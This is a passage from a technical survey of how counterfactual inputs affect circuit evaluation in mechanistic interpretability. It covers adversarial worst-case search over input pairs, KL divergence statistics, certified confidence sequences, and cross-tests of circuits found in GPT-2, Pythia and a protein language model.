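These texts could serve as counterfactual inputs, with the advantage that both come from nearly the same model. But a pair that differs in city, date and founder can't isolate a component that handles cities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses the recovered draws to adjust how closely the new text follows the original, which might reduce the problem.

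The counterfactual text also depends on an assumption about how the model makes random choices. Other ways of making them would give the same probabilities but different counterfactual texts, and no amount of model output can show which is correct. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice mainly by its simplicity and its long history in research on decision-making.

### When the proposer and the tested model learn from the same data

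Language models learn from overlapping text, so a model that proposes edits may have learned the same associations as the model being tested. This could hide a component's effect. Suppose both models associate nurses with women, and a researcher masks "she" in the sentence "The nurse said that she was tired". If the proposer fills the gap with "she" 97% of the time and "he" 3% of the time, a component of the tested model that responds to the pronoun will have an average effect only 3% as large as the effect of changing "she" to "he".

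The stronger the association is in the shared data, the less often the language model proposes replacements that break it. The researcher would then be least likely to notice the component when the association is strongest.

This mechanism is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it directly. BERT's fillers favour grammatical sentences, and further training on film reviews changes the scores. These results show that the proposer's training data affects the conclusion, but not that overlap with the tested model's data makes the problem worse. Kim and colleagues used BERT to explain a classifier built on BERT, but did not compare BERT with an unrelated proposer of similar quality.

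Mayne and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the same model proposed the replacements and was tested on them. They found that a model can't reliably predict where its own answers change. The study provides little evidence about shared omissions, because the prompt named every feature that the model could edit.

Shared training data may also have a benefit. Harbecke and Alt want replacements that are as natural as possible for the tested model, and a proposer trained on similar text is more likely to supply them. An experiment could separate this benefit from the risk of shared blind spots by giving one tested model two equally capable proposers, only one of which was trained on the same data as the tested model. The worry about blind spots would have direct support if that proposer's edits produced smaller effects for components already known to matter, and the difference remained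 when comparing edits that changed the same property.

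## Searching for the input that breaks the explanation

Templates, editors and language models usually generate counterfactual inputs independently of whether the explanation being tested holds on them. A researcher can instead search for the pairs of inputs on which the explanation's predictions differ most from the network's behavior.

This changes what the experiment measures. Let D(x, x′) be the disagreement between a circuit and the full model when the circuit runs on x and everything outside it takes its value from x′. An ordinary evaluation estimates

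average of D(x, x′), with x′ drawn from q(x′|x)

while a search looks for

largest D(x, x′) over all permitted pairs

The maximum error depends on which pairs the researcher permits, but not on how often each one occurs. A circuit that fails badly on one pair in a million can have a low average error but a high maximum. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the general requirement of faithfulness does not specify which comparisons count or how to combine them. The average and the maximum can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same circuit without either being a mistake.

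### The worst cases for three circuits

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits and found that some held up better than others. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, and one for the "greater-than" task of continuing a range of years. The third is in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLP blocks, and it completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions. If a function takes the parameters "current", "text" and "port" in that order, and the docstring has already described the first two, the next name should be "port".

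For each circuit, the test had four steps.

1. Draw 1,000 base inputs and 1,000 counterfactual inputs from the task's templates.
2. Combine every base input with every counterfactual, which gives a million pairs.
3. For each pair, run the circuit on the base input while every connection outside it carries its counterfactual value.
4. Measure how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the full model's, and sort the pairs by the result.

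Nothing steers this simple search towards worse pairs as it goes, so the true maximum could be higher than the one it finds.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token w the probability p(w) and the circuit gives it q(w), the divergence is

sum over all tokens of p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w))

The divergence is zero when the circuit and the full model give the same probabilities. When the full model is almost certain of one name, the divergence is roughly −ln of the circuit's probability for that name. A divergence of 5 then means the circuit gives the name a probability of about 0.7%, and a divergence of 14 means a probability of less than one in a million.

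| Circuit | Mean | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI pair had the base input "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". In the counterfactual, Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink. "Them" is a sensible continuation of that sentence, so components outside the circuit probably carried the counterfactual's answer to the output.

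Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active when the sentence mentions a romantic object. The ten worst pairs alone are weak evidence for this, because they contain only six different base sentences, three with a kiss or a necklace and three with a basketball. Grouping all million pairs by object gives better evidence. "Kiss" and "necklace" had especially bad results in the highest percentiles, although some other objects and object-place combinations also did badly. The templates use only eight objects, so untested objects may do worse.

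The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's. These cases combined a late year in the base input, such as 1694, with a counterfactual year ending in 01. Only five endings are allowed after 1694 (95 to 99), compared with 98 after 1601. If the model spread its probability evenly over the allowed endings, the divergence between its answers to the two inputs would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. This explains why such pairs top the list, but not why their divergence exceeds 5.

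The scores for two of the ten worst IOI cases are also puzzling. In both, the circuit's top answer is the right name, yet the divergence is above 13. The full model is nearly certain of that name, so the divergence should be close to −ln of the probability the circuit gives it. The top token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least 1/50,000, which limits the divergence to about 10.8. The listed answers and scores are therefore inconsistent, and the exact values at the extreme end need some caution.

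### How many pairs are enough

A sample can miss the worst pairs, so the largest value in it is not an upper limit for all pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a weaker guarantee that bounds a high percentile instead of the maximum.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate an upper bound on the true 95th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence. The sample's 95th percentile is too low about half of the time, so the researcher needs a slightly higher value, such as the sample's 96th percentile. Using the 96th percentile requires 1,282 independent pairs to reach 95% confidence.

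To apply the result, the researcher sorts the 1,282 divergences and takes the 1,231st smallest, because 0.96 × 1,282 is 1,230.7. This value is below the true 95th percentile only if at least 1,231 of the divergences are. Each divergence has a 95% chance of being below the true percentile, so the expected number is 1,218, with a standard deviation of 7.8. 1,231 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the expected number, and a count that high or higher occurs slightly less than 5% of the time.

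The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and it requires a modest number of pairs. Widening the margin to 0.04 reduces that number to 59. For the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005, it rises to 31,236.

The pairs must be independent, but the million pairs in the main test are not, because each input appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating them as only 1,000 independent pairs, which gives 91.9% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. Treating them this way understates the information in the data.

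The bound also applies only to pairs drawn the same way as the sample, and it leaves the worst 5% unconstrained. If a circuit fails on one pair in a million, even a million independent draws have a 37% chance of missing the failure.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof instead of sampling. It calls a circuit robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all points within a fixed distance of chosen examples. A proof of robustness rules out even rare failures in that region. But everything outside the circuit keeps the same replacement values throughout, so the guarantee covers only one counterfactual, even though it covers infinitely many base inputs. In a language model, most points near a sentence's embeddings would also not correspond to any text.

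### Whether the pairing caused the failures

Combining every base input with every counterfactual drops the pairing that researchers had used to find the circuits. The original IOI counterfactuals kept the place and the object and changed only the names. The original greater-than counterfactuals kept the event and the century, and the docstring counterfactuals changed only parameter names.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the change. Under Wang and colleagues' explanation, the model finds the right name without using the place or the object, so replacing them should do no harm. The counterfactuals also still follow the task's template. Causal scrubbing likewise replaces supposedly irrelevant parts.

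The argument is fair if the claim is that the circuit does the task whatever happens elsewhere in the model. But a circuit found with the original pairs could not include components that carry the place or the object, because the place and the object were the same in both runs. Crossing the inputs therefore tests a stronger claim than the original experiments supported.

The docstring results suggest that the choice of counterfactual matters a lot. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one counterfactual, a function whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In most of them, the circuit's top answer was "file", which does not appear in the base input. The problem is milder in the IOI list, where five of the ten pairs include the sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. When each counterfactual is paired with a thousand base inputs, one disruptive counterfactual can fill the top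 of the list, so the ten worst pairs may represent closer to one failure than ten.

To their credit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also report a million pairs matched in the original way.

| Circuit | Mean, crossed pairs | Mean, original pairs | Maximum, crossed pairs | Maximum, original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 0.59 | 14.64 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 | 12.07 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 | 5.31 | 0.60 |

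The mean divergence falls by a factor of nearly nine for IOI and about 26 for greater-than. The greater-than circuit has no serious failures left.

The other two circuits still fail on some pairs. Their maxima are now more standard deviations from the mean, at 15.5 for IOI and 9.2 for docstrings. The failures also look different. In one IOI case, Brandon and Rachel had fun at the garden and Rachel gave a kiss. The full model's top answer was "Brandon", while the circuit strongly preferred "Rachel", the repeated name that the procedure should discard. The ten worst IOI cases that the study lists for this test each have a different counterfactual, so no single counterfactual accounts for these failures.

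The pattern of romantic objects is clearer here than in the crossed pairs. Eight of these ten sentences mention a kiss, a necklace or a ring, compared with the four or so we would expect if the object made no difference. The counterfactual has the same object as the base sentence, so the failures can't come from replacing information about the object. They fit the idea that components outside the circuit help to handle the names when the object is romantic. However, the listed examples in the two tests use different wordings, "went to the house" in one and "had a lot of fun at the house" in the other, so the pairing may not be the only thing that changed between the tests.

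The crossed pairs seem to greatly exaggerate how badly the circuits do on the task as first defined, but the IOI and docstring circuits do seem to be incomplete.

### When the metric produces the extreme score

Miller and colleagues reported that a circuit can be faithful on average while its score varies widely from one sample to the next. In response, Wu and colleagues, who found that circuits differ between templates, offer another reason to distrust extreme scores.

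Each pair's score is its unfaithfulness, U, which is how far the circuit's faithfulness is from 1. Faithfulness is the circuit's behaviour divided by the full model's. Behaviour is the change in the output metric between the counterfactual and the base input. On one agreement sentence in GPT-2 small, U was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. The circuits had been chosen for that sentence alone, so the high score couldn't have come from averaging over unsuitable samples.

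The cause is mostly the division. Two invented cases show how it works.

| | Full model's behaviour | Circuit's behaviour | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Sentence B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

The circuit is further from the model on sentence B, but its score is more than fifty times worse on sentence A. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern across templates, tasks and two models. U was highest where the full model's behaviour was close to zero, while the plain gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the behaviour was larger.

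The network itself also contributes. When the full model's behaviour is weaker, the most important connections contribute much less than usual, but the minor ones contribute only slightly less, so the connections left out of the circuit make up a larger share of the total. Wu and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should be more lenient on samples where the model's behaviour is weak. A search that maximised U would do the opposite by selecting those samples.

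This reply doesn't apply to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. Their score is a divergence, so it doesn't involve dividing by a small behaviour. In their worst IOI pair, the full model clearly favoured "Tiffany", with a logit of 19.6 compared with 13.9 for "Sean".

Divergence can also take extreme values. If the full model gives a name a probability of 0.99, a circuit that gives it one in a thousand scores about 7, and a circuit that gives it one in a million scores about 14. Neither circuit would pick the name, so the doubled score overstates the difference between them. If the circuit's probability is exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. Wu and colleagues got infinite values with Pythia-160M because rounding turned very small probabilities into zeros. Their experiments with divergence otherwise led to much the same conclusions as those with differences in logits or probabilities.

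The size of an extreme divergence therefore means little, but the disagreement behind it can be real. The simplest check is to compare the two answers. Answering "Rachel" instead of "Brandon" is a failure on any measure, while slightly different probabilities for the years 95 to 99 may not matter.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) builds this check into the score. It gives the model and the circuit the same short list of possible answers and counts how often they choose the same one, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. By this standard, the greater-than circuit agreed with the model in all ten of its worst cases. Scoring the model's errors separately also helps a search, because a circuit that answers correctly where the full model is wrong has failed to explain the model.

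### States that ordinary inputs never reach

Some wrong explanations survive every possible search over inputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation, using ten simulated systems with a known correct explanation, including a gas, a predator-prey population, and a computer processor. It also introduces six small tests in which a wrong explanation is hard to tell from the right one.

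In one of these tests, an input X sets an internal variable M, which determines the output Y. M can in principle be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the two possible inputs only produce 0 or 2.

| Value of M | Does an input produce it? | Right explanation: is M at least 2? | Wrong explanation: is M at least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

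The explanations disagree only when M is 1, but in ordinary runs M is always 0 or 2. Trying every input therefore won't reveal the error, and neither will copying M from one ordinary run into another. The researcher has to search over internal states and set M to 1 directly.

The benchmark's preferred score, the causal abstraction error, sets variables in the explanation, makes the matching change in the system, and averages the difference between the results. It also changes variables that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect. It was the only score to detect all six kinds of error. The benchmark's version of interchange interventions also detected the error in M, presumably because it drew values from the full range of M rather than copying them from ordinary runs.

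Whether this error should count against the explanation depends on the claim. If the claim is only about how the system turns its two inputs into outputs, the wrong explanation makes no mistakes. It even predicts the result of every patch between ordinary runs. In a trained network, M = 1 would be off-distribution, so the network's response to it may be an accident that an explanation of how the network normally works doesn't need to cover.

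If the claim is about the mechanism, the error matters, because the position of the threshold is part of the mechanism. Someone who used the wrong explanation to steer the system by setting M to 1 would get the opposite of what they intended. Further training might also make M = 1 an ordinary state. Nobody can list every text a language model could receive, so the claim that no input produces a given state is usually a guess. Researchers can fairly report such a failure as a limit on the explanation's range, along with how hard they tried to find an input that produces the state.

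Unnatural states can also make a correct explanation look worse. In the test with M, disturbing the left-out variables sometimes pushed the system into the same unreachable region, which raised the correct explanation's error and made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one. In another test, however, versions of the score without this kind of disturbance never detected a hidden backup route to the output, which became active only when two supposedly irrelevant variables differed.

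Errors that ordinary inputs do reach can still be hard to find because they are rare. Méloux and colleagues compiled small transformers that rank the numbers in a list, then wrote an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of 15 numbers, this happens one time in 15. The number of tests needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list, and they conclude that this number depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the transformer. Seeing an error of frequency p at least once with 95% probability takes about 3/p random tests. That is 30 tests for an error that occurs one time in ten, but three million for one that occurs one time in a million. A search that learns from its earlier results could save the most work on very rare errors like the latter.

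### How adaptive search spoils ordinary statistics

An adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose later tests, breaks two assumptions behind ordinary confidence intervals. The first is that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. A researcher who checks the results after every hundred tests and stops when they look good has more chances to be misled by luck. The second is that the tests come from the distribution the claim covers, whereas an adaptive search deliberately picks tests that the explanation is likely to fail.

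Suppose a circuit fails on 2% of pairs under the stated distribution. If a search draws half of its pairs from that distribution and half from pairs known to make the circuit fail, its failure rate will be 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1, or 51%. The search collects failures efficiently, but this rate is useless as an estimate of how common failures are under the stated distribution.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, repairs both problems with known statistical tools. The researcher first states the distribution Π that the claim is about. Each test then comes from a mixture

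q = (1 − α)Π + α · (any distribution that the search prefers)

and its score gets the weight Π/q. The search may change its preferred distribution after every test, provided that it does so before seeing the next score. In the example, α is 0.5.

| Kind of pair | Share under Π | Share in the search | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit fails | 2% | 51% | 0.02 / 0.51 = 0.039 |
| Circuit works | 98% | 49% | 0.98 / 0.49 = 2 |

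The weighted failure rate is 0.51 × 0.039, which is 2% again. Every mixture includes Π, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α) and no single draw can dominate the estimate.

To allow for repeated looking, Asiaee uses confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can then stop at any point, for any reason. One way to build a sequence is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, with less for later ones. After n tests without weighting, the interval extends either side of the average by

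√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

With n = 1,000, this is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for an interval that is valid only if the researcher fixed n in advance. Allowing the researcher to choose n after looking at the results makes the interval more than twice as wide.

A second construction narrows the range of plausible averages further by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed value. If that value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the method discards any value against which the gambler does so. When the scores vary little, wrong values are discarded quickly, and in the experiments this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the first construction. On IOI in GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the logit difference. After 357 tests, the betting method established that the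 true average was above 95%, while the first construction hadn't done so after 2,000.

Asiaee evaluated the method with 500 runs per setting. In some runs, the interval was checked after every ten tests, and testing stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The intervals contained the true value at least as often as the method guarantees.

The method certifies an average under Π but does not bound the worst case. A circuit that recovered everything on 97% of pairs and nothing on the other 3% would still average 97%. The score also counts recoveries below zero as zero and those above one as one. This hides some of the oddest cases, which a search for failures has to report separately.

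The certified figure also depends heavily on Π. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped internal values between the runs on two images and tested whether a simplified version of the network gave the same answer as the original. One simplified version agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both results were statistically sound.

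Adaptive sampling, which uses past failures to choose later tests, brought little benefit in these experiments. To show that a poor simplification agreed less than 70% of the time, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and adaptive sampling needed 118. To show that a better one agreed at least 90% of the time, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests and adaptive sampling needed 3,800. However, the poor simplification failed on almost half of all tests, so random sampling found failures easily. A circuit that fails very rarely would be a fairer test of adaptive sampling.

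Weights can't correct for a researcher who keeps changing the method until it gives a favourable result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused the answer. To guard against this problem, Eftekharizadeh split the questions into three groups, one for developing each test, one for settling the remaining choices and one for the final analysis, which was run only once. If a test failed on the final group, the rules did not allow another to replace it. Eftekharizadeh argues that if researchers keep discarding failed tests until one succeeds, that success "is not evidence".

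A search for failures is easier to justify, because one genuine counterexample refutes a general claim however the researcher found it. But the researcher still has to decide in advance which pairs are allowed and what counts as a failure, or almost any explanation will fail somewhere. Any pattern among the failures must also be tested on new data. For the romantic objects, that would mean writing new sentences with objects such as roses and love letters, matching them with sentences about equally common unromantic objects, and predicting before the run which group the circuit will get wrong.

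## Checking one finding against several kinds of counterfactual

Every source of counterfactual inputs has its own gaps and artefacts, so it is useful to test a circuit found with one source on inputs from the others. A circuit that works with several sources is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

### The cross-test

The test keeps the base inputs the same and varies only the proposal distribution.

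1. Choose several proposal distributions for the same base inputs.
2. Find a circuit with each distribution, and enlarge it until its faithfulness reaches a set level, such as 85%.
3. Measure every circuit's faithfulness with counterfactuals from every distribution.
4. Divide each score by the score of the circuit found with the distribution used in that test.

The division in the last step is needed because some counterfactuals are harder tests than others. Masking a whole phrase removes more information from the components outside the circuit than changing one name does, so most circuits will score lower when the phrase is masked. After the division, a score of 1 means a circuit does as well on a test as the circuit found for that test.

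Here is an invented result for four distributions.

| Circuit found with | Tested with A | Tested with B | Tested with C | Tested with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The circuits from A and B work in each other's tests, which suggests that they share a mechanism, even if they have few connections in common.

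C's circuit is narrower than the circuits from A and B, which work in C's test, while C's circuit does badly in theirs. In the IOI task, this could happen if Mary gives the apple in C's counterfactual and Bob gives it in A's and B's. A name occurs twice whether John or Mary gives the apple, so C's circuit leaves out any component that signals a repeated name. When Bob gives the apple, that component takes the value it has in a sentence with no repeated name, so C's circuit may fail. The circuits from A and B include the component and still work when Mary gives the apple.

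D's circuit works only in its own test, and no other circuit works there. This could be an artefact, for example if D's texts contain signs of editing and the circuit responds to them. It could also be that D is the only distribution that varies something the model really uses. The scores would be the same in both cases, so the researcher has to examine what D changes.

Two controls make the scores easier to interpret. Finding a second circuit with A on a fresh sample shows how much of the variation is due to sampling. Comparing circuit sizes also helps, because larger circuits tend to do better in every test.

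Agreement between distributions says nothing about properties that all of them leave alone, such as the repetition itself if every counterfactual repeats a name.

### Four ways to break a repeat in a protein

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) ran a cross-test on a protein language model. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as BERT predicts hidden words. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, often with small differences that arose through evolution. If an amino acid is hidden in one copy, the model can look it up in the other.

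The main model, ESM-3, has 1.4 billion parameters. It predicted the hidden amino acid correctly 99% of the time when the copies were identical and 79% of the time when they were approximate.

Each counterfactual changes the copy without the gap, to approximate an input with no repeat. In one example, the copy with the gap is RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG, where each letter stands for an amino acid and the missing letter is V.

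| Counterfactual | The other copy | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| None (base input) | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG | Everything |
| Most similar amino acids | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | Rough chemical properties |
| Least similar amino acids, for half of the segment | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | The other half |
| Reordering | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | Which amino acids occur |
| Masking | All hidden | Only the length |

Similarity here means the score in BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. Each of the four counterfactuals should miss different effects. For example, a component that detects only an amino acid's chemical type might barely respond to the most similar replacement but should respond to the least similar one.

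As a control, Pomerants and colleagues made the same changes to a segment on the other side of the copy with the gap, at the same distance from it as the repeat. Changing the repeat did much more harm than changing this segment, so the model was using the repeat and not just reacting to nearby damage. Replacing half of the amino acids with their least similar counterparts did almost as much harm as replacing all of them, so the researchers replaced only half when finding circuits.

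They scored attention heads and MLP blocks with a fast approximation to patching on 500 pairs, then added the highest-scoring ones until the circuit's faithfulness reached 85%. With counterfactuals that used the most similar amino acids, the circuit needed about 14% of the model's components for identical copies and about 17% for approximate ones (roughly 158 heads and 46 MLP blocks). The other counterfactuals generally produced larger circuits, although the least similar amino acids gave circuits of comparable size for identical copies.

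The small circuits were largely contained in the larger ones, especially for approximate copies. They also remained faithful when tested with the counterfactuals that had produced the larger circuits, so the extra components in those circuits were mostly unnecessary. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. In the invented table, all four would resemble A and B.

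They also checked individual neurons, because some of their neuron labels were groups of similar amino acids from BLOSUM62, and a counterfactual based on the same table might have favoured neurons that fit those labels. When they used reordering instead, they recovered 83.29% of the important neurons, but only 73.5% of those with BLOSUM62 or other biological labels, the group that had prompted the check. Important neurons made up 1.7% of the total, so both figures are far above chance. Sampling may explain some of the missing neurons, since selection was noisy even with one counterfactual. Of the 9,461 neurons selected in at least one of five runs, only 3,394 were selected in four or more.

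This is good evidence that the circuit for using the repeat does not depend on how the repeat is broken. It is weaker evidence about how the model predicts amino acids in general. All four counterfactuals leave the rest of the protein intact, so none would reveal components that rely on clues there. Such clues probably exist, because breaking the repeat hurt the model's predictions less in natural proteins than in random sequences. Pomerants and colleagues also kept only sequences for which the counterfactual changed the model's prediction, which would have removed many cases where the other clues were enough to preserve it.

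Their comparison of different kinds of repeat does show a narrower circuit for identical repeats. Circuits found on identical repeats did not fully recover the model's performance on approximate repeats. The circuit found on approximate repeats did at least as well on identical repeats as the circuits found on identical repeats did. Approximate repeats apparently need the same core mechanism and some additional components.

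### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one kind of counterfactual and varied the words. In their main task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. The counterfactual replaces the final five words with others of similar frequency, so there is no repeated sequence to continue.

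They used words from four frequency bands, plus a control that mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training data. With three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), they obtained 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely change the output when set to their counterfactual values.

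Circuits from the same band, found with different samples of words, overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, whose low overlap had made the circuits look specialised. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.37 for circuits from different bands, compared with 0.39 for two circuits from the same band. Across the five models, the gap between same-band and different-band overlap was 0.013 to 0.032, which was too consistent to be chance but small compared with the variation between samples.

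The circuits also worked on words from other bands. In the four larger models, they produced the right word 88–96% of the time on their own band and 86–95% of the time on the others.

A more direct test started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found in only one condition. If these extra connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010.

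One result did look like evidence of a narrower mechanism. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in those found with common words. Circuit sizes are therefore worth checking before concluding that one mechanism is part of another.

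### Could the test have found a real difference?

A test that finds no specialisation is convincing only if it can detect specialisation when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before looking for circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

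The same procedure detected the difference in all six. The index averaged 0.79 for pairs of circuits for the same rule and 0.21 for pairs for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control is helpful but easy, because the rules depend on different types of component. Mechanisms in a large model could differ much less clearly.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then found another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, in sentences where a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. For the three bands that they could match for word length, connections specific to one band helped on the other bands 94–99% as much as on their own. The advantage on their own band was statistically significant in only one of the five models, where it was 0.019 in accuracy. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger here, and the asymmetry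 reversed in four models, which supports the explanation based on size.

The conclusion covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. The copying test could miss differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all token positions together, so it can't distinguish two bands that use the same connection at different positions. The smallest model was right only 30–67% of the time on the copying task, which makes its circuits hard to interpret.

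Word frequency did have one clear effect. In every model, the prediction settled in a later layer when the words were rare. So circuits can be interchangeable in the test even when the model's processing differs in some way.

### Different circuits for the same computation

According to Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the minimal standard for saying that two models have the same circuit is that the components perform the same function, wherever they are in the network. Circuits within a single model can also do the same job while sharing few connections.

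In an invented example, a model has two routes, P and Q, that both carry the copied word, and either alone is enough. ACDC removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than 0.010.

| Sample | Effect of removing P | What happens to P | What happens to Q | Final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.009 | Removed | Kept, because it is now essential | Q |
| Second | 0.011 | Kept | Removed, because P is enough | P |

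The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, but either one would work on both samples. The difference comes from a change of 0.002 near the cut-off.

Connections specific to one band seem to have been borderline in this way. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked connections with a separate method, 59–84% of the band-specific ones fell outside a circuit of the same size, while connections shared by every condition ranked well inside it. Their evidence doesn't establish whether the model has several independent routes, because much of the variation could come from the search itself.

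A lenient test can cause the opposite error by making an incomplete circuit look adequate. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search removed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all conditions, accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than when they kept only the selected connections. A cross-test with the lenient method could therefore find transfer where the selected connections alone would fail. The protein circuits consist of whole components, so they support a claim about shared components but not about how they are connected.

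None of this settles whether the template-dependent circuits described earlier reflect different mechanisms. The copying rule stays the same however common a word is, but changing a template can alter the order of the names or which noun the verb agrees with, and the model may need a different computation for each template. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between their two groups of templates but substantial overlap within each group, whereas in the frequency study, overlap was nearly as low within a band as between bands.

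The transfer results for templates were also less uniform. In most of the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, although circuit size might explain some of those cases. Franco and colleagues found a head that kept its role but received different signals depending on the order of the names, so sharing a component doesn't guarantee the same computation. To settle the matter, researchers would need to find several circuits for each template and test each one on every other template, keeping only the selected connections.

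### Fixing the counterfactual or reporting the spread

A full cross-test takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours to find their 75 copying circuits, nearly ten hours per circuit, in models that are small by current standards. Researchers have proposed several policies that need less compute, and these detect different problems.

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixes one counterfactual for each example. This requires no extra computation, but it can't show whether a circuit depends on the chosen pairing. MIB also has a private test set for IOI, with names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This set can expose a circuit that works only for familiar words, but not one that works only for the benchmark's way of constructing pairs.

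Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes. They suggest resampling the data at least 100 times, finding a circuit each time, and calling the result stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. This threshold is tentative and does not apply to changes in the kind of counterfactual, which they recommend varying as a separate check.

With fast approximate methods, finding 100 circuits is feasible. At ten GPU hours per circuit, it would take about 1,000 hours.

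The threshold can also mislead in both directions. Circuits from the same frequency band had average indices of 0.39 to 0.79, all below 0.8, yet they worked almost equally well on one another's samples. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the index gives every connection equal weight and could hide a stable core. In the other direction, a circuit that tracks the nearest noun could be perfectly stable on sentences with only one noun, even if the researcher believes it tracks the subject. Reporting how well each circuit works on the other samples would help with the first problem, but the second problem requires different sentences.

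### Pairs that should leave the answer unchanged

Most patching experiments check that an answer changes when it should. RAVEL, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in a model's vectors, also checks that other answers stay the same. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate a method that searches for these locations automatically.

In one example, the base input asks for Albert Einstein's field of study and the counterfactual mentions Marie Curie. Patching the part of the vector that supposedly holds the field of study should change the answer from "physics" to "chemistry", while patching the part for the birth year should leave the answer unchanged.

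The second test is needed because a patch that copied everything about Curie would easily pass the first. RAVEL therefore reports how often a patch changes the intended attribute (the cause score), how often it leaves another attribute unchanged (the isolation score), and the average of the two.

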